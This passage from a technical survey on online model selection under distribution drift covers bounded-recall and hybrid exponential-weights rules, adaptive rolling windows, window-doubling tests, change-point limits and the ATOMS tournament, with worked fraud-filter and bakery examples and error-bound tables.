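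The value of α doesn't depend on w, so a lead of 0.01 over half a million steps counts no more than a lead of 0.01 over a hundred. This is because the losses themselves can change, and a longer window doesn't protect against that. If noise were the only danger, ignoring the window's length would waste information, since longer windows reduce noise.

To bound the excess risk, let vᵢ be model i's average loss on the prediction window and pᵢ the probability that the rule draws it. The expected excess risk is the sum of three parts:

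- the average of vᵢ − uᵢ, weighted by pᵢ, which is how much worse the drawn model gets;
- the average of uᵢ − (lowest past loss), weighted by pᵢ, which is what the learner gives up by not always taking the leader;
- the lowest past loss minus the lowest loss in the prediction window.

The last part, the error in forecasting how well the best candidate will do, is at most 2/√K on average for any m. The learner loses on the order of (log m)/α by not choosing the leader, because a model that trails the leader by much more than that has almost no weight.

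How much the drawn model worsens takes the most work. Define the soft minimum of the losses as

S(u) = −(1/α) ln(exp(−αu₁) + … + exp(−αuₘ)),

a smooth stand-in for the lowest loss. A small change in the losses changes S by the average of those changes, weighted by pᵢ. For larger changes, the weighted average equals the change in S plus a correction for the curvature of S. The change in S is small on average for the same reason as the change in the lowest loss.

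A counting argument like the one for variance limits the correction. Joining two neighbouring blocks never lowers the average value of S, and S stays within a range of width 1, so this average rises by at most 1 in total over all K lengths. Qiao and Valiant show that the correction at each length is at most (16α + 8) times the rise at that length, so its expected value at a random length is at most (16α + 8)/K. The factor grows with α because S then has sharper corners, and a slight change in the scores switches the choice to another model. With ERM the factor is unbounded, so the argument fails.

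Ignoring constants, the total is α/K + (log m)/α + 1/√K. With the best α, it is of order √(log m / log n), compared with √(m / log n) for ERM. Qiao and Valiant's first paper had left open whether any rule could achieve the smaller rate. However, the constants in the proof are large, and the bound for 16 models falls below 1 only after several hundred doublings.

If the loss is convex in the prediction, as it is when the bakery counts how many loaves its forecast was off by, the operator can instead average the models' forecasts using the same weights. This does at least as well on average as drawing one model, but the operator has to run all of them.

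### What a short memory costs

The soft rule is fairly close to the best possible with bounded recall. For every bounded-recall learner, Qiao and Valiant construct a sequence on which its expected excess risk is at least of order log m / log n (or a constant, if the constant is smaller). For m = 16 models and n = 2²⁰ steps, this bound is 0.2, compared with 0.45 for the soft rule, ignoring constant factors in both.

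In an example of the construction, one candidate model always has zero loss. Eight others have losses that stay at 0 or 1 for w/2 steps at a time, with a coin toss deciding each stretch. The last w steps cover two such stretches, so each of the eight has a one-in-four chance of zero loss over those steps. On average two of them do, and the last w steps of data can't distinguish them from the perfect model. A learner that picks at random among the models with zero recent loss chooses the perfect one only 41% of the time. Otherwise it chooses a model whose losses over the next w steps depend on new coin tosses, with an expected loss of 0.5. The learner's expected excess risk is therefore about 0.29.

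A learner that kept data from ten windows would have 20 coin tosses per impostor. The chance that any of the eight still had a perfect record would be less than one in 100,000.

A single set of impostors works against only one scale of window, so the adversary uses several sets. Half of the m models have short stretches, a quarter have longer ones, an eighth longer still, and so on, leaving one perfect model. This covers log₂ m of the K possible scales. Because the adversary knows how the learner draws its window lengths, it can cover the scales that the learner uses most. The learner therefore picks an impostor with probability at least order (log m)/K.

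The problem is easy if the learner can remember everything and knows that one candidate is perfect. In Qiao and Valiant's rule for this case, the learner stops at a random time, discards every model that has made an error so far, picks one of the survivors at random and uses it for one step. The chance of an error at a given step is the share of survivors that err at that step. These shares add up to at most ln m over n steps, since there are m models and one always survives, so the expected excess risk is at most (ln m)/n. For 16 models and 2²⁰ steps, that is less than three in a million.

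### Scoring on a longer stretch

Usually no candidate is perfect, and a record that goes back to the start may be mostly stale. Qiao and Valiant's *hybrid* rule keeps more than the last w steps but not everything. It has a setting Δ, which fixes how much longer the scoring stretch can be than the prediction window:

1. Draw w at random from 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(K−Δ).
2. Cut the sequence into stretches of 2^Δ × w steps and pick one at random.
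3. Cut that stretch into 2^Δ blocks of w steps and pick one of them at random as the prediction window.
4. Add up each model's average losses on the blocks of the stretch that come before the prediction window.
5. Draw a model with probability proportional to exp(−η × its total), where η plays the part of α.

With Δ = 5, a stretch has 32 blocks. The learner scores the models on 0 to 31 blocks, with an average of 15.5. If it draws the first block of the stretch, it has no scores and picks a model uniformly at random. The extra history needs no extra storage, because in both soft rules the learner fixes its window before any data arrive and has to keep only one running total per model.

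Against the eight impostors above, with η set for 16 models, the hybrid rule picks the perfect model about 15% of the time after one block and about 97% of the time after 15 blocks. It is more cautious than ERM at first, but becomes less so as evidence accumulates.

The proof treats each block of the stretch as one round of a game in which the learner picks a model every round. By a standard guarantee for exponential weights with the right η, the learner's average loss over 2^Δ rounds exceeds that of the best single model by at most √(ln m / 2^(Δ+1)). The hybrid rule picks one round at random, so its expected loss equals the learner's average loss.

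That compares the learner with the best model for the whole stretch, while excess risk compares it with the best model for the prediction window alone. Let L(w) be the lowest loss that any candidate achieves on a block of length w, averaged over all blocks of that length. L can only rise or stay level as w doubles, because one model must serve for longer, and it lies between 0 and 1. The difference between the two benchmarks is L(2^Δ × w) − L(w). Averaged over the random choice of w, most of the terms cancel, and what remains is at most Δ/(K − Δ + 1). So

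expected excess risk ≤ Δ/(K − Δ + 1) + √(ln m / 2^(Δ+1)).

For 16 models and 2²⁰ steps, Δ = 5 is best and gives 0.31 + 0.21 = 0.52. A longer stretch of recent data gives the learner more evidence, but the best model for that stretch is then a worse substitute for the best model for the window.

The bound now depends only very weakly on m, because the number of blocks has to grow in proportion to log m and so Δ grows only with log log m. Δ must also grow with log log n to keep the square-root term from dominating in long sequences. The bound is therefore of order (log log m + log log n)/log n.

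No learner that fixes its window beforehand can do better than order log log m / log n. Suppose the prediction window covers four stretches that the learner hasn't seen, and in each stretch a separate coin toss sets each model's loss to 0 or 1. The model the learner chooses has an expected loss of 0.5. With 16 models, the chance that at least one of the other 15 has zero loss on all four stretches is 62%. Remembering past data doesn't help the learner, because the tosses haven't happened yet. With m models, one of them can have zero loss on about log m stretches in a row. The adversary therefore has to guess the scale of the window only to within a factor of order log m, which leaves about log n / log log m scales to choose from.

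For two candidates, the upper bound is of order log log n / log n and the lower bound is of order 1/log n. Qiao and Valiant do not close this gap. They also have no useful lower bound for a learner that has few candidates and uses the data it has seen to decide when to choose.

The number of candidates must be finite. Suppose the candidates are all filters that flag payments above some threshold, and any threshold is allowed. An adversary places the first payment in the middle of the range of thresholds and tosses a coin to decide whether it is fraudulent, which rules out half of the thresholds. Each later payment falls in the middle of the remaining range and is labeled the same way. Some threshold makes no errors on the whole sequence, but the learner has to predict a fresh coin toss every time, so the expected excess risk is at least 0.5 for any rule and any length of sequence. This happens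 even though the class has a VC dimension of only 1. In Helmbold and Long's setting, where inputs come from a fixed distribution, a learner can follow slow drift in such thresholds. An operator who wants a guarantee against arbitrary sequences should start with a short list of thresholds.

### Are the rates too slow to use?

The table compares the rules for 2²⁰ steps. The first three columns of figures omit constants and use base-2 logarithms. The last column gives the hybrid rule's full bound with the best Δ.

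| Candidates | ERM | Exponential weights, last w steps | Hybrid | Hybrid, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 1,024 | over 1 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 1,048,576 | over 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

These guarantees are weak in practice. With 16 candidates, the hybrid rule's bound reaches 0.1 only after 159 doublings, and ERM's only after 6,400. The bank's two filters differ by 0.04, so a bound of 0.37 is too loose to distinguish them.

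The bounds hold for every sequence, including ones designed to defeat the rule. The lower bounds show that no rule of the same kind could shrink the error much faster, so the slow rate comes mostly from the problem itself. An operator who wants a better bound has to assume something about the data, such as the limit on drift used to derive the cube-root rates.

That reply holds for the theorems, but the rules are too cautious for ordinary data. For two models and 2²⁰ steps, α is about 4.5. Even if the bank's scores showed the difference of 0.04 exactly, the soft rule would pick the worse filter 46% of the time, for an expected excess risk of about 0.018. ERM with an eight-week window had an excess risk of 0.0005. The hybrid rule is almost as cautious. With Δ = 3, its best setting for two models, it would still pick the worse filter 44% of the time after seven blocks. An operator with reason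 to think that drift is mild should use a much larger α. The more useful lesson is that when many candidates are nearly tied, a tiny lead on recent data is weak evidence, and a longer record helps to identify the ones that were only lucky.

### What the freedom over time and length rules out

Chen and colleagues stress that a worst-case guarantee on a single forecast requires both the moment and the length to be random. Bounding the average excess risk over a whole run doesn't require a random moment, because the hybrid rule's bound is an average over all blocks of the chosen length. An operator can draw w once, choose a model for every block in turn and clear the totals at the start of each stretch. The average excess risk over the run has the same bound as long as the data don't react to the choices, but no particular block has a guarantee.

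The random window length is harder to accept in practice. At 100 payments a week, the bank would need about 200 years to process 2²⁰ payments. The bounded-recall rules have a 5% chance of drawing the longest window, which would commit the bank to one filter for a century. The hybrid rule with Δ = 3 draws shorter windows, but its longest still lasts 25 years.

The guarantee no longer holds if the window length is drawn only from a sensible range. Suppose an operator has 1,000 candidate models and will consider only windows of 28 to 60 days. In Qiao and Valiant's construction for this case, a coin toss sets each model's loss to 0 or 1 for a week at a time. A 60-day window contains at most nine new tosses per model, so the chance that at least one of the other 999 models has zero loss on all of them is about 86%. The expected excess risk is at least 0.15, however long the stream is.

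The bakery changes forecasters only at month ends, so it can treat each month as one step. With two forecasters and 64 months, the hybrid rule's best bound is 0.58, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible monthly loss, and the owner might still have to keep one forecaster for 32 months. Months are nearly equal in length, so the bakery's switching times are almost regular. *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* extends its results on irregular starting points to forecasting the best candidate's loss, but it leaves for future work how well a learner can choose among models when it can switch only at irregular times.

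## Letting the data set the window length

A learner that draws its window length at random ignores what the scores show about the pace of change. If the last eight weeks and the last 32 weeks give very different averages for the same two fraud filters, something has probably changed and the 32-week average is out of date. Han and colleagues turn this comparison into a rule that sets a new window length for every choice and does not require a limit on the drift.

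### The adaptive rolling window

The rule chooses between two models, A and B. For every scored item, the operator records A's loss minus B's loss. Let a(k) be the average of these differences over the last k periods, n(k) the number of items in that window, v(k) the sample standard deviation of the differences, and R, as before, the width of the range in which a difference can lie. The operator also sets a small error probability δ′. For every window length k, from one period to the whole record, the rule computes

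width(k) = v(k) √(2 ln(2/δ′)/n(k)) + 8R ln(2/δ′)/(3(n(k) − 1)),

disagreement(k) = the largest value of |a(k) − a(i)| − width(k) − width(i) over all shorter windows i, or zero if none is positive.

It uses the window with the smallest sum of the two. It then picks A if that window's average is zero or negative, and B otherwise.

The width estimates the error from limited data. It is Bernstein's bound with the sample standard deviation in place of the unknown true one, and its second term is about four times as large to allow for error in that estimate. The disagreement estimates the error from stale data. Two windows can have different averages because of noise or because something changed. Subtracting both widths from the difference removes roughly as much as noise can explain, so any remaining difference suggests change. The rule compares each window only with shorter ones, whose data are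 fresher on average.

The calculation takes little memory or computing time. For each period, the operator needs to keep only the count, the sum of the loss differences and the sum of their squares. With 200 periods, there are 19,900 pairs of windows to compare.

This example applies the rule to the bank's two filters, where B became the better one eight weeks ago. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every average equals its expected value and every width is one standard error, or 0.05/√k.

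| Window (weeks) | Average | Width | Disagreement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.040 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 2 | +0.040 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 4 | +0.040 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 8 | +0.040 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| 32 | −0.020 | 0.009 | 0.033 | 0.042 |

The 16-week average differs from the eight-week average by 0.040. Their widths account for 0.030 of that, leaving 0.010. The rule picks eight weeks, the best window, without using the date when the fraudsters changed their methods.

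If the bank allows every window length, the rule picks 13 weeks instead. The 13-week average is +0.009, which differs from the eight-week average by 0.031, just within the two widths combined. The rule therefore doesn't detect a problem with the five old weeks, and including them makes the width smaller. In general, the rule tends to include old weeks until they change the average by more than noise could explain. Here the average still favours B, the right filter, but by a thin margin. With real, noisy scores, a bank that always used 13 weeks would pick the wrong filter about 25% of the time, compared with 1.2% for eight weeks.

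### Why the result is within a factor of three

Let D be the true performance difference in the current period, and let stale(k) be the largest gap between D and the true difference in any period of window k. Suppose the widths are wide enough that

|a(k) − D| ≤ stale(k) + width(k) for every k,

which holds with probability at least 1 − 2tδ′ for a record of t periods. Two averages can then differ by at most the sum of their errors. Since a shorter window is never staler than a longer one that contains it, the disagreement that remains after subtracting the widths is at most 2 × stale(k).

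Call the chosen window c, and compare it with any other window k. If k is shorter than c, then

- |a(c) − a(k)| ≤ disagreement(c) + width(c) + width(k), by the definition of disagreement;
- disagreement(c) + width(c) ≤ disagreement(k) + width(k), because c has the smallest sum;
- disagreement(k) ≤ 2 × stale(k), as just shown.

So |a(c) − a(k)| is at most 2 × stale(k) + 2 × width(k). Adding the error of a(k) itself gives

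|a(c) − D| ≤ 3 × (stale(k) + width(k)).

If k is longer than c, then stale(c) ≤ stale(k), and the error of a(c) is at most stale(k) + width(c). Since width(c) is at most disagreement(k) + width(k), the error is at most 3 × stale(k) + width(k). In both cases the error is at most three times the bound for window k. This holds for every k, including the best one, which the operator cannot identify. The excess risk of choosing between two models is at most the error in the estimate of D, so the same limit applies to it.

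For the bank, the best window's bound is 0.018, and the guarantee limits the error to three times that, about 0.053. The 13-week estimate differs from D by 0.031, well within the limit. But the filters differ by only 0.04, so an error within the limit can still be large enough to make the bank pick the wrong one.

The widths in this bound come from the data. Replacing them with true standard deviations gives an *oracle inequality*, a guarantee that a method does nearly as well as the best choice made with knowledge of the drift. If the operator sets δ′ = δ/(3t), then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most three times the smallest value, over all k, of

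3√L × stale(k) + σ(k) √(2L/n(k)) + 10RL/n(k), where L = ln(6t/δ)

and σ(k) is the true standard deviation of the loss difference, averaged over the window. With 32 weeks of 100 payments and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.83, which says nothing about a choice that can cost at most 0.04. With 10,000 payments a week it is 0.028. The bank's excess risk is either 0 or 0.04, so a limit of 0.028 means that the rule picks the better filter with at least 95% probability.

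The inequality is more informative about rates. Up to a logarithmic factor, the rule does as well after an abrupt change as someone who knew when the change happened, and under gradual drift it reaches the cube-root rate without the operator supplying a limit on the drift. The logarithmic factor comes from checking every window length. Han and colleagues note that sharper probability bounds would reduce it from log t to log log t.

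### A method for choosing a bandwidth

The rule adapts an idea from curve fitting. To estimate a curve at one point from noisy observations, a statistician averages the observations within some distance of it, called the *bandwidth*. A narrow bandwidth leaves the estimate noisy, and a wide one flattens real bumps. The right bandwidth depends on how smooth the curve is, which nobody knows in advance. A look-back window is a bandwidth that extends only into the past, because the point being estimated is the present.

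Goldenshluger and Lepski (2008) solved this problem in *Universal pointwise selection rule in multivariate function estimation* for large families of averages, including those that stretch further in some directions than in others. They compare each estimate with versions smoothed a second time by every other member of the family, subtract an allowance for noise, and treat the largest remaining difference as a sign of bias. The selected estimate comes close to the best in the family for almost any curve.

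The rule's error depends heavily on the size of the noise allowance. Lacour and Massart (2015), in *Minimal penalty for Goldenshluger-Lepski method*, studied a simple version in which the allowance is a constant times the variance of each estimate. If the constant is below 1, the rule picks nearly the smallest bandwidth available, and the error does not vanish however large the sample. If it is above 1, the error stays under control. Their simulations on six distributions showed the same jump, though not always exactly at 1. They also showed that the best constant lies very close to the jump, so an operator who tunes it finely risks setting it too low. They suggest finding the jump in the data and then doubling the constant in the final sum.

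The bank's one-standard-error widths have a milder form of this weakness. Even without drift, the one-week and 32-week averages would differ by more than their combined widths 23% of the time, and the rule would count the excess as staleness. With widths of 2.4 standard errors, this would happen about 0.3% of the time.

### Experiments on papers and apartments

Han and colleagues used the rule in a knockout tournament, which compares candidates in pairs, and tested it against fixed windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods. In simulations where the quantity to predict stayed constant, the rule did about as well as the long windows. When the quantity went through jumps, waves, calm and random steps in turn, and the noise was low, the rule beat every fixed window. With ten times the noise variance, the changes were harder to see, the longer fixed windows were steadier, and the rule was competitive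 with them.

The first real dataset contains 118,883 machine-learning papers posted on arXiv over 200 weeks from March 2020. The task is to estimate the share of each week's papers that concern deep learning, judged by words such as "neural" in the abstract. The five candidates are averages over the last 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 weeks of training data. From each week, 15 papers were used for training, five for validation and the rest for testing. The second dataset is the Dubai apartment sales, with the logarithm of the price as the target.

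| Look-back window for scoring | arXiv topics, excess risk (×10⁻³) | Dubai prices, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods (the whole record) | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |

"Excess risk" in the arXiv column means the squared distance from the true share, so it includes the best candidate's own error. In percentage points, the typical error is about 4.9 for the adaptive rule, 8.2 for the one-week window and 4.1 for the best fixed window.

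Long windows suit the topics, which drift slowly, and short windows suit Dubai prices, which change abruptly. The adaptive rule avoided the bad choices on both, which is its main purpose. But it did not beat the best fixed window on either, and a fixed window of 16 periods matched it exactly on both, so an operator who made a sensible guess of medium length would have done just as well. The rule would help most where a guess could be badly wrong, or where the pace of change varies within a record, as in the low-noise simulation.

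These runs also departed from the theory. Han and colleagues set R, the range constant, to zero, which removes the second term of every width. With five validation papers a week, that term would have made the one-week width about twice the range of the loss difference. They also fixed δ′ at 0.1. The guarantee can fail with probability up to 3tδ′, which exceeds 1 from the fourth period on, so it is vacuous in these experiments. For a record of 200 periods and δ = 0.05, the theory requires a first term of about 4.5 standard errors, but they used 2.4. The results therefore support a practical rule with the same form as the theorem's but smaller margins.

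### Doubling the window until the averages disagree

Mazzetto and Upfal reached a similar guarantee by a different route, and their method also covers training a model from an infinite class. It answered an open question that Hanneke and Yang had posed in 2019, whether a learner could find the best window without prior knowledge of the drift. Their algorithm starts with the latest observation and repeats one test:

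1. Compute the average loss of every model in the class over the last r observations and over the last 2r.
2. Find the largest difference between the two averages for any one model.
3. If it is at most 4S(r), double r and repeat. Otherwise stop and train on the last r observations.

Here S(r) is the noise margin for r observations, which shrinks roughly as 1/√r. The algorithm tests only whether a longer window would improve the error bound. It never estimates the drift, which would be impossible with one observation per period. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, explains that a single draw from each distribution is too little to measure how far apart the distributions are.

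The proof uses the bound 21 × S(r) plus the staleness of the window. Doubling the window reduces the first term by about 6.1 × S(r). It raises the staleness by at most the true difference between the r-window and the 2r-window, which exceeds the observed difference by at most S(r) + S(2r), or about 1.7 × S(r). If the observed difference is at most 4 × S(r), staleness therefore rises by at most 5.7 × S(r), and doubling does not make the bound worse. If the observed difference is larger, some period among the last 2r differs from the present by more than S(r), and the error from stale data is at least that much for every longer window. In either case the chosen window is within a constant factor of the best, a little over 20 in the proof.

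Not knowing the drift adds little to the algorithm's error bound or computation. S(r) contains a term √(2 ln(log₂ r + 10)/r), where the logarithm grows only from 2.3 for one observation to 3.4 for a million. A million observations need at most 20 tests, whereas comparing every pair of window lengths would take about 500 billion. Mazzetto and Upfal prove a matching lower bound for binary classification. Given any limits on how far past distributions may lie from the present one, every algorithm has some sequence within those limits on which, with probability at least 1/8, its error is of the same order as the best window's bound.

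The second step of the test can be hard because the class may contain infinitely many models. For yes-or-no classifiers, it can be done by flipping the labels of the newer half of the last 2r examples and running ERM on all 2r. This finds a classifier that does well on the older half and badly on the newer half, and its difference is the largest in the class if the class contains the opposite of every classifier in it. The exact minimisation is still infeasible for many useful classes, and an approximation that is off by a factor of up to α weakens the guarantee by a factor of order α².

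With two finished filters, the test compares averages just once. The bank's eight-week and 16-week averages differ by 0.040. If S(r) is one standard error, the threshold is 4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.071, so the algorithm never stops doubling the window and picks the wrong filter. A switch 32 weeks ago would have stopped it, because the threshold would then be 0.035.

Later work removes some of these restrictions. The first algorithm uses the same noise margin for every distribution, although some are much easier to learn than others. If an online retailer sells thousands of items but most purchases are of a few, the noise is lower and a shorter window is enough. Mazzetto estimates the noise from the purchases themselves, so the list of items may be unknown, change over time or be infinite. The estimated noise may not fall steadily as the window grows, so the newer algorithm compares each longer window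 with several shorter ones, much as the adaptive rolling window does.

*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses no window. Its method describes the record with Haar wavelets, as an overall average and the differences between neighbouring blocks at each scale. It shrinks these numbers towards zero by a fixed amount, sets any smaller than that amount to zero, rebuilds the sequence and takes the last value as its estimate of the current difference. In the bank's last 16 weeks, only the number comparing the newer half with the older half differs from zero, and it is 3.2 times its standard error. Shrinking it by one standard error gives an estimate of +0.0275, which favours B. The theoretical amount is about 5.7 standard errors, which would reduce the number to zero and leave no evidence for B.

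The Haar method matches Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee up to logarithmic factors, and training a classifier takes one run of ERM instead of a number that grows with log n. Smoother wavelets can follow a trend, which an average over a window cannot do, but Baby and colleagues note that their guarantees are not always as good as Haar's. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses a simpler method for fitting risk models, keeping the longest window that does not disagree significantly with any shorter one. With the bank's expected values and one-standard-error widths, this method would also give 13 weeks.

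### Changes that the data cannot show

All these methods detect a change only once the data contain enough evidence of it. Suppose the bank uses widths of 2.4 standard errors, as in Han and colleagues' experiments, and has a long record from before the switch. Eight weeks after the switch, with all averages at their expected values, the adaptive rolling window picks a 38-week window and the wrong filter. It first picks the right filter 28 weeks after the switch. With widths of one standard error, it does so after five weeks. Larger widths prevent false alarms in quiet periods but make the rule slower to respond to a change.

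With the wider margins, the delay lasts about 2,700 scored payments. That is about three weeks for a bank that checks 1,000 payments a week and less than a week for one that checks 10,000. If the filters differed by half as much before and after the switch, the delay would be four times as long. A fixed eight-week window lags by about four weeks at any volume, so it responds sooner than the cautious rule at 100 payments a week and later at 10,000.

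Part of this delay is unavoidable. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) proves that a detector with false-alarm probability α needs a delay of at least order σ² ln(1/α)/κ² after a jump of size κ in data with noise σ. For the bank, κ is 0.08 and σ is 0.05 a week, so with α = 0.05 the delay is a little over one week, ignoring constants. If jumps come closer together than this, no detector can locate them reliably, because the next jump arrives before there is enough data to detect the last one.

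Small changes can also be undetectable in hindsight. *Optimal Change-Point Detection and Localization* (2020) measures a jump by its *energy*, which is roughly its size in standard deviations of the noise, multiplied by the square root of the length of the shorter stretch on either side. For long records of n observations, no test reliably detects a single jump with an energy below about √(2 ln ln n). This threshold barely grows with the length of the record, from 1.8 for 200 observations to 2.3 for a million. The smaller a jump is, the more observations must follow it before a test can reliably detect it.

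The factor-of-three proof shows why undetected changes do limited harm to the estimate. A change that no comparison detects is no larger than the noise margins allow, so it cannot shift the average by much more than noise already does. But if two models differ by less than the margins, an undetected change can still reverse their order, and the operator then chooses the worse model and loses the full difference between them.

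No window includes data on a change that happens after the last observation, so that change adds to the error of any model chosen for next week.

The rule also gives the operator no measure of how accurate its estimate is. Under the oracle inequality, the error is close to the best possible, but the size of that best error depends on the unknown drift. In *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, Sahu and Wells (2026) prove a strong form of this limit for bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the outcome of the option it uses. At every round, the learner must report an interval that contains the current difference between two options' success rates, and the intervals must be valid for every pair of rates that change no faster than a known bound.

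Sahu and Wells show that a learner that keeps its regret low cannot also report narrow, valid intervals, even when the two success rates are in fact constant, at 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose a rate may change by at most Δ over a share Δ of the run. Each use of the worse option adds 0.5 to regret on average, so a learner with a regret of r uses it at most about 2r times. A temporary bump of height Δ in the worse option's rate can fit into a stretch of the run that contains only about rΔ of those uses. Detecting the bump takes about 1/Δ² uses, so if rΔ³ is small, the bump could have happened undetected, and a valid interval has to allow for it.

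The interval's expected width must therefore be at least of order r^(−1/3) at some point in the second half of the run. For a regret r of one million, that is about 0.01, ignoring constants. If the learner knew that the rates were constant, two million uses of the worse option would be enough to estimate its rate to within about 0.0003. Sahu and Wells conclude that a window set by the data is not enough when the learner has tried an option too rarely to check that the wider window is safe. The learner can still explore less when its forecasts of the outcomes prove accurate, and their procedure does this without losing validity.

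The bank avoids this problem as long as it scores both filters on the same payments. It would have this problem if it blocked every payment that the filter in use flagged and never learned which of them were legitimate.

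## Choosing among many models and training windows

The adaptive rolling window chooses between two models, but most operators have more candidates. Capponi and colleagues had 168 for each series in their test on stock returns, which makes 14,028 pairs. Even running every comparison might not produce a ranking. Each pair has its own look-back window, so A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. The operator needs a rule that uses few pairwise comparisons to choose one model and adds little error.

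### Brackets and pivots

The knockout tournament of Han and colleagues compares models in pairs, advances the winners to the next round, and selects the last one left. Each comparison eliminates one model, so choosing among m models takes m − 1 comparisons.

The weakness is that small errors can add up. Suppose a comparison may pick the worse model, but only if its risk is at most U above the other's. Take eight models and U = 0.01. The best model has a risk of 0.30 and loses its first match to one with 0.31. That model loses the semi-final to one with 0.32, which loses the final to one with 0.33. No single mistake cost more than 0.01, but the choice is 0.03 worse than the best. In general the error can reach U times the number of rounds, which is log₂ m rounded up, or eight for 168 models. (An appendix by Han and colleagues gives the extra factor as √(log m), but the sum behind it has about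 log₂ m equal terms.)

Capponi and colleagues replace the bracket with a tournament that they call ATOMS, for Adaptive Tournament Model Selection:

1. Draw one of the remaining models at random as the pivot.
2. Compare the pivot with every other remaining model, using a separate adaptive window for each pair.
3. If the pivot wins every comparison, choose it and stop.
4. Otherwise keep only the models that beat the pivot, and return to step 1 unless just one is left.

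The chosen model's risk is at most 2U above the best model's, however many candidates there are. The proof depends on the round in which the best model drops out. If the best model was the pivot, every survivor beat it and so has risk within U of the best. If another model was the pivot, that pivot beat the best model, so the pivot's risk is within U of the best. Every survivor beat the pivot, so its risk is within U of the pivot's and therefore within 2U of the best. If there are no survivors, the pivot is chosen. Later rounds choose only among the survivors, so the 2U bound still holds.

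Random pivoting needs more comparisons than the bracket. A random pivot loses to half of the other models on average, so each round removes about half of the remaining models. If the comparisons agree with some ranking, the expected number is a little under 2m. For 168 models, that is about 325, compared with 167 for the bracket.

Both guarantees require every comparison to be within U at once, so the error probability δ′ for each window must shrink as the number of models grows. For a record of 350 periods and an overall failure probability of 5%, the theoretical margin is 4.6 standard errors with two models and 6.5 with 168.

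### A separate window for every pair

Suppose the bank adds a third fraud filter, C, which has made two fewer errors per 100 payments than B for the past year. A and B swapped ranks eight weeks ago, so any comparison with A should go back only eight weeks. But if the bank also compared B and C over eight weeks, it would pick the wrong one 13% of the time, assuming they disagree as often as A and B do. Comparing them over the full year would reduce this to 0.2%. A single window for all pairs would have to be short enough for the least stable pair, which would make every other comparison noisier.

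Pairing also cancels noise that the models share. The bank would need about 60% more payments if it scored its filters separately, and pairing reduces the data needed far more for stock returns. Suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% and two models' forecasts typically differ by 0.1 percentage points. Each model's squared error depends almost entirely on how far the market moved that day. If the operator scored the models on different days, the difference between two single-day scores would have a standard deviation of about 2 (in squared percentage points). Scoring them on the same day reduces this to about 0.2, because the square of the market's move is in both scores and cancels. The paired comparison therefore needs about a hundredth of the data. Giving each model its own adaptive window and comparing the averages would lose part of this benefit, since the averages could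 cover different periods.

The guarantee for ATOMS compares models by their *shortfall*, meaning a model's risk minus the risk of the best possible predictor. With high probability, the square root of the chosen model's shortfall exceeds that of the best candidate by at most a constant times

M √(ln(mt/δ)) × √(smallest value, over windows, of V(k) + 1/n(k)).

Here M is a limit on the size of outcomes and predictions, t is the current period, n(k) is the number of scored items in a window of k periods, and V(k) is the largest total variation distance between the current period and any period in the window. Han and colleagues had a similar bound for their bracket, but only under the assumption that the distribution of inputs never changes. Capponi and colleagues drop that assumption, which would be hard to defend for financial data.

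### Flexible models need older data

So far the candidates have been finished models. Somebody also has to decide what kind of model to train and how far back the training data should go, and these two decisions depend on each other. For a model fitted by ERM to n examples from the last k periods, Capponi and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor and with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ (lowest shortfall in the model class) + M² (r + ln(1/δ)/n) + M² V(k).

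The first term is misspecification, the error that remains with the best model in the class. The second is statistical uncertainty, in which r measures how well the near-best models in the class can fit pure noise in n examples. For a linear model with d inputs, r is at most of order d/n. The third term is the error caused by drift.

A more flexible class lowers the first term and raises the second. A longer window lowers the second and can only raise the third. The stock data has 129 inputs, and 64 months give about 1,075 training days once a fifth of the days are set aside. An ordinary linear fit would then have an estimation error of roughly an eighth of the noise variance, which is more than the twentieth of the variation in returns that the best method explained. The linear models in the test all penalize large coefficients, which reduces this error.

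As with the choice between two filters, opposite futures can follow the same past, so no fitting method can remove the drift term in the worst case. Suppose a street festival falls on 5% of days. The bakery's sales were normal on past festival days, but from now on festivals will either raise or lower them by one unit, the largest deviation possible. The model makes the same festival forecast g in both cases. Its squared error on festival days is (g − 1)² or (g + 1)², and the larger of the two is at least 1. Averaged over all days, the shortfall is therefore at least 0.05, the total variation distance between past and present, in one of the two futures. The general version of this construction gives a lower bound of V/4, where V is the largest distance allowed.

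This shows that the upper bound of Capponi and colleagues is tight in the drift term, but they take it as proof that the whole bound is tight. Their lower bound contains 1/n where the upper bound contains r, so it doesn't show that the dependence on r is unavoidable for flexible classes.

Their worked example has one observation per period and an input x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected outcome is c x + γ sin(2πx), a straight line with a small wave on top, and the slope c moves by η every period. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. A linear model can follow the slope but misses the wave. A kernel model, which fits smooth curves of any shape, can capture both but learns more slowly. Up to constants, the bounds for a training window of k periods are

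linear: γ² + 1/k + kη

kernel: k^(−2/3) + kη.

For the linear model, the best window is of order η^(−1/2) and the error is of order γ² + η^(1/2). For the kernel model, the best window is of order η^(−3/5) and the error is of order η^(2/5). The linear model therefore has the smaller error when η is large compared with γ⁵. Setting γ to 0.1 and all constants to 1 gives these figures.

| Drift per period (η) | Linear: best window | Linear: error | Kernel: best window | Kernel: error |
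|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 3,120 | 0.008 |
| 0.00001 | 316 | 0.016 | 784 | 0.020 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.030 | 197 | 0.049 |
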